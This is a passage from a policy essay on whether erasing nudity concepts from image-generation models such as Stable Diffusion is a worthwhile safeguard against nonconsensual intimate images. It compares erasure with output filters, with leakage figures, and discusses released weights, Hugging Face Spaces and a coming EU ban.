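Providers also have other safeguards, such as filters on prompts and finished images. These can fail under attack. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports success rates of 3.3% to 20.7% for specialised attacks on several hosted generators. Erasure could mean that fewer unwanted images reach the final filter, which would help most if the two safeguards tend to fail on different requests.

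With released weights, the developer loses this control. Users can retrain or replace the model, and others can keep distributing copies after a site bans them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face after another platform, Civitai, removed them. Erasing a concept from a new copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't remove the old copies from circulation.

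Erasing a concept from a downloaded model's weights still has one advantage over using a separate filter. A user can switch off Stable Diffusion's original filter with a small change to the code, while undoing an edit to the weights requires an attack, some retraining or a different download. Erasure may stop a user who accepts the default model, but probably not one who follows a guide to replacing it.

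Hugging Face Spaces fall between the two cases. The weights are often public, but a visitor using only the browser can't change them. AI Forensics had a language model read the code of popular Spaces and found evidence of output checks in only 3% of them. None checked inputs. A developer who put a well-erased model in such a Space could make plain requests for the erased concept fail even without a filter, although the visitor could switch to another Space.

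The code audit couldn't have detected erasure, because erasure changes a model's weights. The test of nine models could have detected its effects, but it doesn't show why two of them failed to comply. In August 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) added a prototype that automatically tests whether a hosted app can produce these images. Running that test on Spaces with and without an erased model would be an easy way to measure how erasure affects the results of plain requests, but it wouldn't show whether users then go elsewhere.

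### When partial protection does harm

A defender of erasure can reasonably argue that it is useful even though attacks can defeat it, because preventing some abuse is worthwhile when the harm is this common. UNN's *One in 15 adults has experienced abuse involving AI-generated images* reports that 7% of adults in the same international dataset said they had been victims. Preventing abuse when images are created also matters because, according to the Google study, much of this material stays in direct messages or private cloud storage, where moderators are unlikely to see it.

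The best answer from a critic is that erasure may change what the developer does. Suppose that a filter on finished images catches 90% of nude pictures, an invented figure, and that it works equally well on either model. With Hsu and colleagues' plain prompts, the four possible set-ups would let through these shares:

| Set-up | Nude pictures that reach the user |
|---|---|
| Original model, no filter | 52.63% |
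| ESD, no filter | 12.63% |
| Original model with filter | 5.26% |
| ESD with filter | 1.26% |

Adding erasure to the filter cuts the leakage by about three-quarters, but replacing the filter with erasure more than doubles it. On these figures, the replacement lets more nude pictures through whenever the filter catches more than 76% of them. A developer who believed a claim that erasure "cannot be circumvented" might drop the filter and think the service had become safer.

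False assurance could also lead a developer to release weights it would otherwise have kept private. That release would add to the tools people can misuse, even if the model blocks most plain requests. If the developer would have released the weights anyway, erasing nudity first is probably an improvement, provided only the erased version becomes available.

This question may become more pressing in Europe because of a European Union ban described by Bouchaud and Semenzin. The ban is due to take effect on December 2, 2026, and covers systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images as well as systems without reasonable safeguards against them. A developer might cite erasure as such a safeguard. A regulator would then need to know how often plain and reworded requests still succeed on the deployed system, and whether the developer had kept its other protections in place.
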